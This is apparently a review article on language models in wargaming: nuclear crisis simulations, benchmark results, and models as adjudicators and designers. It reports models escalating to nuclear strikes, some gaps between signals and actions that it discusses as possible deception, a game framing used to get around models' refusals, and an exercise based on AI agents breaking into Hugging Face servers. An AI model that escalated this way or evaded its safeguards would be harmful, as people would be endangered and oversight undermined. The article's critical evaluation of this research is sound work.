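| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back while its opponents gained territory. The highest step it reached in a game was typically 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, its highest step was typically 900. Claude's was typically around 850 in both kinds of game.

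GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. On the lower-stakes steps, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but on steps between 200 and 500 it went further than its signal in 70% of cases.

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and 76% reached a threat against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents escalated the lower steps it had chosen. Payne lists these two attacks as choices in some footnotes but attributes both to accidents in the main results.

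Threats rarely worked, and the opponent moved down the ladder only 25% of the time after a move on one of the nuclear steps. The ladder had eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model used any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was the return to pre-crisis positions, which came up 45 times.

### How much the rules decided

The rules explain part of these results. After each turn, the side on the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who made a concession therefore lost territory to any opponent who didn't, and got nothing in return, because peace and saved lives earned no points. Every game also produced a winner, either by knockout or on territory when time ran out. Refusing to concede under such rules is competent play. Payne's finding still has some force, because no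 player tried even a symbolic gesture, which was only five points below the starting line and would have given up hardly any territory.

Some scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear war. According to the briefing for one of them, whoever strikes first will probably survive, and success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in that scenario, so the attack may show little more than that Gemini followed the briefing. Payne compares Gemini's talk of unpredictability as a strategic asset to Richard Nixon's "madman theory", but in some games Gemini was playing the leader described as unpredictable, which is a simpler explanation.

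The effect of deadlines is harder to judge because no scenario was run both with and without one. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games but lost all four without a deadline, which would happen about 3% of the time if its wins were distributed at random. The two groups of scenarios therefore probably affected it differently, but the cause could be the deadlines or the scenarios' wording. The best evidence for the deadlines is a scenario about mining rights, which had a deadline but mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in it and won both games.

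Even if the deadline was the cause, the game's rules may explain its effect. In one match, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier empty threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout, a swing of nearly nine points in two turns at most. When one sudden escalation can outweigh the rest of the game and the opponent has no time to respond, escalating at the end is good tactics. Real crises also have ultimatums and deadlines, but no rule ends the war the next day and declares whoever is ahead the winner.

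Accidents also raised the totals. Any move at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally rising one to three steps, so a move that only brought nuclear weapons forward could become a nuclear strike. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The count of all-out wars includes accidents, so the count of smaller strikes probably does too. Payne has published the data, so anyone could do a recount using only the moves the models chose.

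The gaps between signals and actions are also weaker evidence of deception than they seem. Each player saw the opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the accompanying action. A false signal therefore couldn't fool the opponent when it was sent, and could only affect how believable later signals looked.

Still, the rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently. In the scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and did nothing worse than announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario under the same rules, their game reached a threat against cities within 16 turns.

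### Cooperative words and severe actions

A month after Payne's tournament, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). They used four exercises that graduate students had already played in groups, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. Six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, received the same background material and menus.

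In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of 63 decisions. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33% of 45 decisions. Random picks from menus of the same size would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so in that round the models predicted those choices no better than chance.

The procedure may explain much of the drop. The students discussed the first-round results before making their second choices, but the models had to choose for both rounds at once, without seeing any results. The same model also chose for every side, while each group of students had to guess what the others would do. A fairer test would give each country its own copy of the model and show it the first-round results.

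The models' explanations were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, and seldom about defeating a rival. The most common label, "strategic stability and de-escalation", applied to just over a third of them. But its definition also includes deterrence and sending signals to adversaries, so an explanation with this label could be conciliatory or confrontational. The study reports these labels only for the models, not the students, so it can't show that the models argued more cooperatively than people.

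The actions were more severe than the arguments suggested. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became more severe. A planner who reads only a model's reasoning could easily underestimate how far its moves have escalated.

### Why the same model can look like a hawk and a diplomat

Two studies from August 2026 help explain the contradiction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move in a short board game where only the model's side had nuclear weapons and launching them always won. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do in 151 short scenarios written for the study. Seventy-six of the scenarios were crises with five possible responses, from no escalation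 to the use of nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, as well as in the tournament and the student exercises:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country in a crisis with a fixed last turn | GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against other models |
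| Touchent | Make the last move when launching always wins | GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | All eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and a strike in under 2% |
| Solopova and colleagues | Choose policies for every side | GPT-5.2 argued mostly for stability and cooperation |

Each row shows how GPT-5.2 responds to one kind of task, so no single row represents its behavior in general. A planner needs to know which task is closest to the game they intend to run.

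The menu of actions offered to a model has a large effect on what it does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the eight-country game to study the laws of war. Six countries chose from 30 actions, half of which were strikes on named types of target, including hospitals and refugee camps. Over 90 games, Llama 3.1 struck a civilian target at least once in 67% of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17%. Even Llama averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes per game, out of up to 252 actions, but a single deliberate attack on a hospital is a serious failure for a system that advises commanders. The rates are weak evidence of how often a model would propose such a target unprompted, because the menu suggested it.

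Fixed answer choices can also make models look less cooperative than they are. The benchmark's 25 arms control scenarios offered only two options, cooperating or not, and two of the eight models chose not to cooperate in about 70% of answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of these prompts, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 answers proposed cooperation with conditions, which is how most real arms control works.

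The framing of a prompt can determine whether a model plays at all. When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. Touchent then presented the decision as a move in an academic game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians. Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

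The name of the country had a larger effect. When the models advised North Korea, they recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of their answers, compared with about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Drinkall kept the countries anonymous and only moved the crisis between Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea. The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets, and it made a difference in only a few cases to strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports. So there is better evidence that models react to which country they advise than to where the crisis takes place.

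Language can change how a model plays the same game. In a version where its side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning clearly mattered, but so did the instruction itself, since telling Sonnet to reason in English more than doubled its launch rate on the English prompt.

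Japanese also reduced launches for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 53% to 13%, while French and Portuguese raised them to 100%. But five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language, so using Japanese doesn't reliably prevent launches. In Japanese, Sonnet's reasoning included far more references to moral costs and human lives, although the prompt contained none. A model playing a Japanese cabinet may therefore behave quite differently in English than in Japanese.

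Results for one version of a model also don't carry over to the next, or even to other models the same company sells at the same time. In the scenario where their side was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10%.

Finally, a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent models can still escalate. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, and it chose both no escalation and actual nuclear use more often than the other models. Even many runs can miss rare events, so although Sonnet never launched in the 30 Japanese runs, that result is compatible with a true launch rate of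 almost 10%.

### Can a model represent a real adversary?

So far there is no good evidence that a language model can realistically play a foreign government. None of these studies compared a model's moves with those of an actual government. The closest comparisons used security experts and students playing a role. Human players have the same weakness, because an American officer who plays Beijing isn't a Chinese leader. A planner can reasonably ask whether the model plays the adversary better than the person who would otherwise do it.

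Models have trouble playing different kinds of people, which may be a bigger problem than their aggression. An adversary is worth simulating because it has different goals and thinks differently, but the simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices. In the benchmark's 25 scenarios about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, models recommended against it in at least 99% of answers. That may be good advice, but several governments have built nuclear weapons, and a model that almost never recommends doing so can't represent them. The experiment with pacifists and sociopaths used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A planner can check this in an afternoon by running the same crisis with two very different leaders and comparing the moves.

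A proper validation would start with one country and one type of decision, such as how China responds to a blockade. The model and specialists on that country would play the same brief separately, and other specialists would judge the moves without knowing which came from the model. The comparison should cover the full range of choices, since a model can match the average and still never make the unusual move that surprises a government.

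The main constraint is the number of human games. With 48 human games, the margin of error for an action that half the teams choose is about 14 percentage points, however many games the model plays. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points for a comparison between human teams and the model would take about 190 games each. Few organisations could afford that, but several could pool their results if they used the same brief.

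Testers should also change the brief and check whether the model's moves change as specialists expect. A new leader, a weaker army or a lost ally should affect the moves, but the order of the listed options and small changes in wording should not. If writing the brief in another language changes the moves, specialists have to judge which version behaves more like the real government.

Replaying past crises is of limited use as a test, because the model's training data includes how they ended. A safer method is to have the model and the specialists forecast what the real government will do over the next few months, and score both. Language models are already good at short-range forecasts, so the model might do well. But a government's behaviour in quiet months is limited evidence of what it would do in a war, and no crisis between great powers has yet led to nuclear use. Predictions of wartime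 and nuclear decisions therefore can't be fully validated, whether they come from models or people.

A model can give a team practice and suggest moves the team hadn't considered, provided a specialist can overrule moves that the real adversary would never make. However, how often the model makes a move doesn't measure how likely the adversary is to make it. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 games, that doesn't mean the adversary has a 30% chance of using them, and a different menu of actions or one extra sentence in the prompt could change the number greatly.

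## Language models as designers, facilitators and adjudicators of wargames

Besides its players, a wargame needs people to write the scenario, the briefings and the injects, which are prepared events, such as a cyberattack or a leaked memo, that the facilitator introduces during play. Others answer questions about the rules, adjudicate, keep a record and work out afterwards what the players learned. Most of this work is reading and writing, and armed forces are short of people who do it well, so it is an obvious use for a language model. Errors matter more here than when a model plays one country, because a bad ruling changes the situation for every player.

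### How Snow Globe connects the jobs

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a free program that can give each of these jobs to a model, a person or a mixture of the two. It runs games in which players describe their moves in their own words. One agent, called the control, does everything except play:

1. The user types a short prompt. The control writes the situation, suggests who the main players are and drafts injects.
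2. The program sends each player the story so far and asks, "What action or actions do you take in response?" A model that plays also gets a description of its character, such as a lawyer or a data scientist.
3. If the players form a team, each member answers separately and a team leader combines the answers.
4. The control turns everyone's plans into an account of what happens over, say, the next month. Its prompt ends with "Include unexpected consequences."
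5. The program adds this account to the history, a running list of everything that has happened, and the next turn begins.
6. After the game, the user can question the control about the history, for example, "Was a lawyer consulted at any point?"

The history connects the jobs because every later prompt includes it, but this also preserves mistakes. If the control wrongly writes on turn two that a port burned down, both sides plan around the loss until the game ends.

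Hogan and Brennen list two common faults in the rulings, which are repeating the previous turn and including plans that no player made. They also argue that this kind of invention makes open-ended games possible, since an adjudicator has to come up with events that nobody ordered. That is only partly right, because an adjudicator can fairly invent a riot in the capital, but inventing a naval attack that the player never ordered takes a decision away from the player.

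In Hogan and Brennen's main test, two fictional countries claimed the same province. When the prompts told both leaders to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games. It broke out in 4 of 20 when one leader was willing to start a war, and in 14 of 20 when both leaders put their national aims ahead of peace. Hogan and Brennen conclude that a player's character affects the outcome. However, the adjudicator wrote the outcomes, so some of these wars may reflect how it tends to rule on two warlike plans. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the plans fixed and repeat only the rulings.

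Snow Globe can run on a gaming laptop. It finished a simulated exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more. But much of the reason for holding such an exercise is that colleagues find out during that time that they disagree.

### Writing the game and explaining the rules

Drafting is now the most routine of these uses. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner writes that models can draft scenarios and injects, take notes, help with rulings and produce a first version of the report. The practitioner calls this "pretty normal" for people who have put the time in, but says most of it was demonstration material about a year earlier.

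The best evidence on quality comes from *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (Meerveld et al., 2026), in which wargaming experts compared texts by people with texts by a model, for tasks across the life of a wargame. The experts judged the model's texts to be as good as or better than the human ones on every task where a comparison was possible. This is encouraging for anyone who has to write many injects quickly, but the study didn't compare the games that people played with the texts.

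In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling show how much work is left after a language model drafts material for a game. They work for the German armed forces' planning office and first developed their prototype wargame at a NATO hackathon in Amsterdam in 2024. A single player defends the Baltic states over ten rounds and plays up to three cards in each. The developers gave GPT-3.5 some existing cards as examples and asked for more, including cards based on real attacks. One new card recreates the 2015 theft of emails from the German parliament and lowers the player's morale score.

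The developers then reviewed every card and adjusted its points where necessary. A realistic, well-written card can still ruin the game. If most cards take two or three points from the opponent and a new one takes eight, players will use little else. Nobody would notice this imbalance from the text alone. Maps took far more attempts than cards.

After each round, the prototype's model also writes short news stories about the enemy's moves as a local journalist might see them, a task human staff would rarely have time for. The player reads about a power cut, for example, and has to work out whether it was an attack, whereas in a board game they would see the enemy's card.

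Players can use a chat window to ask a language model about the rules. This is useful because wargame rulebooks can run to 30 dense pages, and players often don't like to ask a human facilitator the same thing twice. Weller and colleagues had no systematic way to tell whether the model was interpreting the rules correctly, so they checked its output by hand. Its replies also slowed the game and were sometimes in the wrong format. Software can now enforce a format, but the answers can still misstate a rule.

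### NATO's experiment in the mud

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tested language models in several of these jobs together on 28 November 2025, in a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. (Rasputitsa is the season when roads in Russia and Ukraine turn to mud.) The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) divides the experiment into three phases.

In the first phase, AI played a whole game without people. The story held together well, but the centre reported "critical procedural failures" without giving examples. In a game with strict rules, procedure includes the order of the phases and how far a unit may move.

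People joined for the second phase, in which the AI explained rules, helped with rulings and interpreted players' intentions. It was good at teaching the rules but bad at applying them accurately. For the third phase, the centre put the rules into structured formats and repeated the test. The centre reports that the AI followed the rules significantly better and gave significantly clearer rulings.

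Structuring a wargame's rules might help a model apply them correctly. For example, a rulebook could state that wheeled vehicles move at half speed in mud unless they are on a paved road. In a structured version, the model first has to fill in three fields (vehicle type, ground and road), which determine the speed. It can still fill in a field wrongly, but it can't leave out the road.

The centre made all of these judgements itself and published no error counts. People had also already played with the system once before they tried the improved version, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, the same weakness appeared in Snow Globe, where rulings could read well but include plans that nobody had made. For games with fixed rules, it is safer to have ordinary software apply the rules and the model explain them.

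A model can help write that software. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026) describes using AI-assisted coding to run his own military logistics wargame a thousand times. He is a retired American officer who used to develop and facilitate wargames at the Army War College. A mistake in such a program will affect every game, but a person can find it in the code and fix it once.

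### Kriegsspiel at the Army War College

The Army War College instead removed most of the rules from its wargame. It took the idea from free Kriegsspiel, a later form of the nineteenth-century Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced umpire decided the outcome of each clash. The earlier version, introduced by a lieutenant named von Reisswitz, had used dice and tables, and many officers found it slow. Free Kriegsspiel was faster but needed good umpires, and one critic complained that nobody present knew how to "conduct it rightly".

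*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes the modern version, a three-day exercise called Pacific Strategy. One team of students plays China, which invades Taiwan after a declaration of independence, and the other plays the United States. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second two months of war, and the third 72 hours of fighting. On each turn, the teams brief their instructors for half an hour and hand in a plan, usually five to ten pages long, with a map.

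The instructors and the model divided the work like this:

| Job | Instructors | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Decided which enemy units a team had found | Helped write the intelligence summary |
| Rulings | Discussed the main results and decided the large battles | Looked for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome |
| Consequences | Corrected errors and changed events to suit the lesson | Wrote a timeline, estimated losses and drafted the report |

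The loss estimates are the riskiest part of this arrangement. In the model's report on one Chinese assault, two amphibious brigades had lost about 70% of their strength in the south, and another held the port of Taichung at about 40% strength. The instructors had decided how the battle went. The model then looked up the units in the exercise handbook and generated approximate losses without any combat calculation. This is acceptable for teaching, because students need some number to plan their next turn, but the 70% figure is a guess and not evidence about a real invasion.

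In this first trial, the instructors didn't tell the model how to judge the plans. It judged them on whether the risks were worth the likely gain, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they treated allies. Spahr and colleagues observe that these criteria generally mirror the curriculum. This is unsurprising, since the instructors had uploaded the course material and told the model to prioritize it.

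Several things went wrong:

- The government's approved tool, Ask Sage, kept freezing and losing information, so all the groups switched to commercial products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They often used instructors' own paid accounts.
- This raised a security problem. The material was unclassified, but it could show an outsider how American officers think.
- The model sometimes invented things, and instructors had to edit them out.
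- Basic facts kept causing delays, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours.

The last problem is easy to fix with a sheet of agreed figures, which would give both teams the same answer without asking a model. For example, a carrier travelling at 30 knots covers 2,160 nautical miles in 72 hours. The instructors want to prepare something similar.

Spahr and colleagues, who all work at the college, call the results "universally positive". They report no survey and no comparison with classes that played the older game. The college also dropped the strict rules when it added a model, so students may have liked the exercise mainly because they no longer had to learn a rulebook.

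### GenWar: from plain speech to a physics simulation

In GenWar Sim, a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the language model plays no part in determining combat results. The system uses AFSIM, a simulation the American military already uses to model weapons and battles. Normally an analyst writes down how each ship or aircraft should behave and then codes this into AFSIM. According to the laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, a language model can do this work.

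A player gives an order in ordinary English, such as attacking in one place and defending another. The language model translates the order into database entries. The simulator AFSIM reads the entries, carries out the commands and calculates the result, which the model then describes in ordinary English. If an expert finds the move unrealistic, the players can go back one turn and try something else.

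The main claims about GenWar all come from the people who are building it:

| Developers' claim | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|
| A new scenario takes less than two weeks to set up | The laboratory reports having done this, but gives no details |
| Results arrive in about a minute instead of months | The months refer to full studies, which are far more detailed |
| The system gives "70% to 80% solutions" | This is a figure of speech and not a measured accuracy |

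The second claim comes from AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, and the third from a Military Times interview with the lab's head, Kevin Mather. The developers are fairly open about GenWar's limits. They don't expect it to replace traditional studies, and Mather doesn't claim that its AI players make optimal decisions.

The weak point is the translation of players' orders into AFSIM commands. Suppose a naval commander says, "Keep them out of the strait, but don't start anything." The model must turn this into positions, patrol routes and a rule about when ships may open fire. If it enters "fire on any vessel that crosses the line", AFSIM will simulate a battle that the commander was trying to avoid. None of these accounts reports how often the model's commands match what players meant. In a demonstration shown by AFCEA, the team confirms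 its orders before the simulation runs. This would catch the mistake, provided the team sees the actual commands and not just a summary.

Going back a turn lets players learn from a mistake straight away, but it also has a drawback, because a team that retries a plan six times will probably find a version that works. The final report should mention the other five attempts, which GenWar records in its log.

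In the same Military Times article, Benjamin Jensen, whose benchmark tested models' advice in crises, calls AI support for wargames a great idea if people document and evaluate it properly. He worries about strategic analysis that amounts to "Here is what an LLM said". GenWar partly addresses this worry by using a tested physics simulation. But a model of physics can't predict whether an ally will close its airfields or a parliament will vote for sanctions, and many of the most important moves in a wargame are decisions like these.

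### Four ways to rule on a move

When no simulation can settle a move, the designer has to decide how much freedom the adjudicator gets. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested four methods that wargamers have used for decades or longer. In his version of each, a player proposes an action and claims a chance of success, and the adjudicator sets a target for a 20-sided die:

- **Rigid:** A rulebook sets the target. Epstein's formula is (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1, so a claim of 60% gives a target of 9.
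- **Semi-rigid:** The adjudicator starts from the rulebook's figures and may adjust them, but has to give a reason.
- **Free:** The adjudicator sets the target from its own judgement and treats the player's claim as just one more argument.
- **Panel:** Several adjudicators rule separately, without seeing one another's answers, and the median counts.

The War College used free adjudication with a model's help, while AFSIM is a very elaborate kind of rigid adjudication.

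An action succeeds if the die shows the target or higher. With a target of *T*, the chance of this is:

(21 − *T*) / 20

A player who needs at least 9 on a 20-sided die has a 12/20, or 60%, chance of success. If another adjudicator sets the target at 12, the chance falls by a quarter, to 9/20, or 45%. But the outcome changes only if the die shows 9, 10 or 11, which happens 15% of the time. So two adjudicators can disagree quite a lot about how hard something is and still usually produce the same result.

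Most rulings also include a bonus or penalty on the roll, which makes them harder to compare. In one case, four models set targets of 11, 12, 14 and 17 with bonuses of 3, 6, 3 and 9, so the chances of success were 65%, 75%, 50% and 65%. The lowest and highest targets gave the same chance of success. Anyone who uses a panel should therefore take the median of the chances rather than the targets.

### Judging the same 378 actions again

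Epstein drew 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about a real incident of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script. Epstein had other adjudicators rule on the same actions with the same die rolls, so any difference in the result had to come from the ruling.

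He also had two models judge everything again, to see how often they would contradict themselves:

| Outcomes that changed when the same model judged again | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under free adjudication, that is 50 to 60 of the 378 outcomes. It is unsurprising that a model given a starting figure from the rulebook is steadier than one without, so the size of the effect is more useful than its direction. Part of the effect may come from changes to the models, since the repeat runs came six weeks after the originals and the companies could have changed their models in between.

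Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain the models' consistency. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

Under free adjudication, replacing one model with the other changed 17.5% of outcomes, but rerunning either model changed almost as many. The change of model added about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. A team choosing between models would probably do better to decide first how much freedom to give the model.

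The panel consisted of four models from different companies. It changed 40 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 (72%) to 279 (74%), so 24 failures must have become successes and 16 successes must have become failures. Comparing only the success rates would therefore understate the panel's effect on the players' individual actions.

Disagreement among the members didn't warn the facilitator about doubtful rulings, as it is supposed to in a panel and which would have been another advantage over a single model. The panel departed from the rulebook about as often when its members' answers were close together (9.1% of rulings) as when they were far apart (10.5%). No member answered "not sure" in any of the 1,511 rulings, although they all had that option. Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so it isn't known whether its rulings are more consistent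 from run to run than a single model's.

### Conclusions that rest on a few rulings

A few changed rulings matter little if a conclusion depends on hundreds of them. One conclusion of the exercise, that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, depended on 15. If each ruling has a 5% chance of changing when the model judges again, and the rulings are independent, the chance that all 15 stay the same is:

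0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

If each ruling has a 15% chance of changing, which is typical of free adjudication, the chance that all 15 rulings stay the same is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. The true chance may be somewhat higher, because similar actions came up in several games and the rulings probably weren't fully independent. In the experiment, the number of games in which the agents resumed the work changed in all four repeat runs that Epstein checked. With Gemini under semi-rigid rules, it fell from eight to six.

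Another conclusion, that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and in eight games in one repeat run. The individual rulings were no more reliable. Even at 5% noise, at least one of the 190 would almost certainly change. But the conclusion depended on a running total reaching a threshold, and changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel if an adjudicator consistently favoured one side.

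An organisation can use the game's log to count the rulings behind each conclusion, and having a model judge 15 actions again costs very little. If the answer keeps changing, the organisation should report that the game didn't settle the question.

### Why consistent rulings can still be wrong

The rulebook in Epstein's exercise is consistent, since the same submission always gets the same target, but it is easy to exploit. A player who claims a 90% chance of success gets a target of 3, while one who claims 30% for the same action gets a target of 15. The rulebook then adds a bonus of up to three points if the player lists more arguments for the action than against it. Players claimed an average chance of 59%, and the rulebook gave them 74%. Applying the rulebook repeatedly would not show whether 74% is too generous.

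A model's rulings can be consistent and still wrong. If its training data leads it to overrate amphibious landings, it will overrate them again on a second run, and a model from another company may share the mistake. Epstein states that he measured how much rulings vary, not whether they are right. No human adjudicators have ruled on the same actions, although he plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of them without seeing the models' rulings. His results therefore favour semi-rigid adjudication for its consistency, but they don't show whether its rulings are better.

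Without human figures for comparison, it is also hard to judge how bad 15% is. Experienced umpires might well change as many of their own rulings if they had to repeat them after six weeks. They would also know more about the game than these models, which were given only the scenario, the proposed action, each side's resources and their own earlier rulings. Since the players followed a script, they couldn't object to a ruling or adapt to it, as real players would. Epstein runs the consultancy that produced the exercise, so an independent repetition with a different game would be very useful.

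How to check a model's rulings depends on the kind of move. For a missile strike, a designer can compare them with a simulation or test data. For a diplomatic offer, the best available comparison is with the rulings of several specialists who judge the offer separately. The range of their rulings matters as much as the average, because a designer can expect little more than that the model's ruling will fall within that range.

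### Keeping the record and analysing it

Several armed forces are now trying models for analysis. In October 2026, Harper reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* on a planned American tournament in which Marines and others will play against an AI-controlled adversary and get a review tool that includes a language model. The US Naval War College recently held Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe simulation as central to the game's adjudication and mention that the college experimented with AI tools for analysis during play. In Britain, the engineering company Frazer-Nash has government funding for models that let analysts ask questions about a game's data, and it claims that they greatly reduce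 the workload.

These examples show that the work is under way, but not yet whether the analysis is good. A digital game records orders and results in detail, but it may record very little about why the players gave those orders, which is usually what the sponsor wants to know. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, argues that the reasoning behind decisions is the output worth keeping. If the team explained its reasoning only in conversation and nobody recorded it, a model will probably still give a sensible answer when someone asks why Blue held back its submarines. The analyst needs to know whether that reason came from a player or from the model.

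A similar danger arises when the model that reviews a game also adjudicated it. Suppose it rules that a blockade failed because insurers refused to cover the ships, then reads the record after the game and reports that insurers are decisive in a blockade. That finding would come from the model's own ruling rather than from the players.

### What nobody has tested about facilitation

Models have had more practice at explaining the rules than at any other part of a facilitator's job. A good facilitator also watches the players. She notices when a logistics officer stops talking after a general dismisses his objection, and brings him back into the discussion. She holds back an inject because the team is finally having the argument the game was meant to provoke. After the game, she gets the losing side to explain its assumptions without making anyone defensive.

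None of the exercises described here measured whether a model can do this. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) leaves such work to people, along with the final say on rulings and the task of finding out what the sponsor really wants to know, which often emerges in informal conversation rather than in the first meeting. This is one practitioner's opinion, but a 2025 study gives some support to the emphasis on people. Epstein, who co-authored the study, describes how 16 specialists in crisis exercises tried to agree on what makes an exercise work. They gave priority to clear objectives, facilitation and the discussion afterwards. They didn't consider realism essential, whereas models have so far mostly been used to add realistic detail.

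A model might still help a facilitator by following the conversation and pointing out that one player hasn't spoken for twenty minutes, or that two teams are using the word "blockade" differently. An organisation could test this by running the same game with a dozen groups and giving half of the facilitators a model to assist them. A month later, the organisation could ask the players what they remember and whether they have changed any plans.

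## How model errors reach decisions, and which checks help

A mistake at the start of a planning exercise can reach the final decision even if every later step goes well. In an invented example, planners at a hospital in northern Portugal want to avoid running out of a common injectable antibiotic, and they use the same language model for everything from the list of drivers to the final summary.

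### One missing driver

The model's list of drivers includes Chinese export restrictions, European price caps, a merger of wholesalers and a dozen others. The list omits the Italian factory that fills the vials for both the hospital's supplier and that supplier's main competitor. Nobody has asked the chief pharmacist, who knows about the factory because it once delayed an order.

The omission then passes through every step:

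1. The morphological box has no row for the factory, so all four scenarios assume that somebody can fill the vials. A consistency check finds nothing wrong, because nothing in the box contradicts this.
2. The forecasting system gives good probabilities for the questions it receives, but none of them is about the factory.
3. In the wargame, China restricts exports and the hospital switches to the competitor. The adjudicator rules that the switch works, since nothing in the game's history suggests otherwise.
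4. The summary for the board reports that a second supplier did well in every scenario and in the wargame.

The board now has what looks like several separate confirmations, but they all depend on the same list. Suppose it can afford either a contract with the competitor or a six-month stockpile. With invented numbers, the chance of a shortage by 2030 is:

| Option | From the listed drivers | From the factory | From either |
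|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 20% | 38% |
| Second supplier | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Stockpile | 14% | 4% | 17% |

The last column assumes the two causes are independent, so its value for the second supplier is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%. The board sees only the first column of numbers and signs the contract, although the stockpile would protect the hospital much better.

Using the same model at every step makes the omission hard to notice, because each prompt includes the previous step's results and asks the model to build on them. A fresh question, such as "What could make both suppliers fail at once?", might well bring up shared factories in general. But the fact that these two companies share one may not be published anywhere. In that case, a better model or a hundred more runs won't reveal it, and the planners will have to ask the pharmacist or check the contracts.

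No published experiment seems to have followed an error through a whole exercise, but one trial shows how a model's early influence can last. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, an INSEAD working paper, 305 MBA students worked on a strategy problem. Students who used a model came up with more options. Their options were also less focused if they used it while defining the problem, but not if they used it only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers suggest that the model's early description of the problem anchored the later search for options. In *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, a registered plan for what appears to be the same trial, students explain why a company's profits are falling and then brainstorm options. Less focus isn't always worse, and the working paper's summary doesn't report whether the students' final choices were good.

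### Forecasting with a model's help

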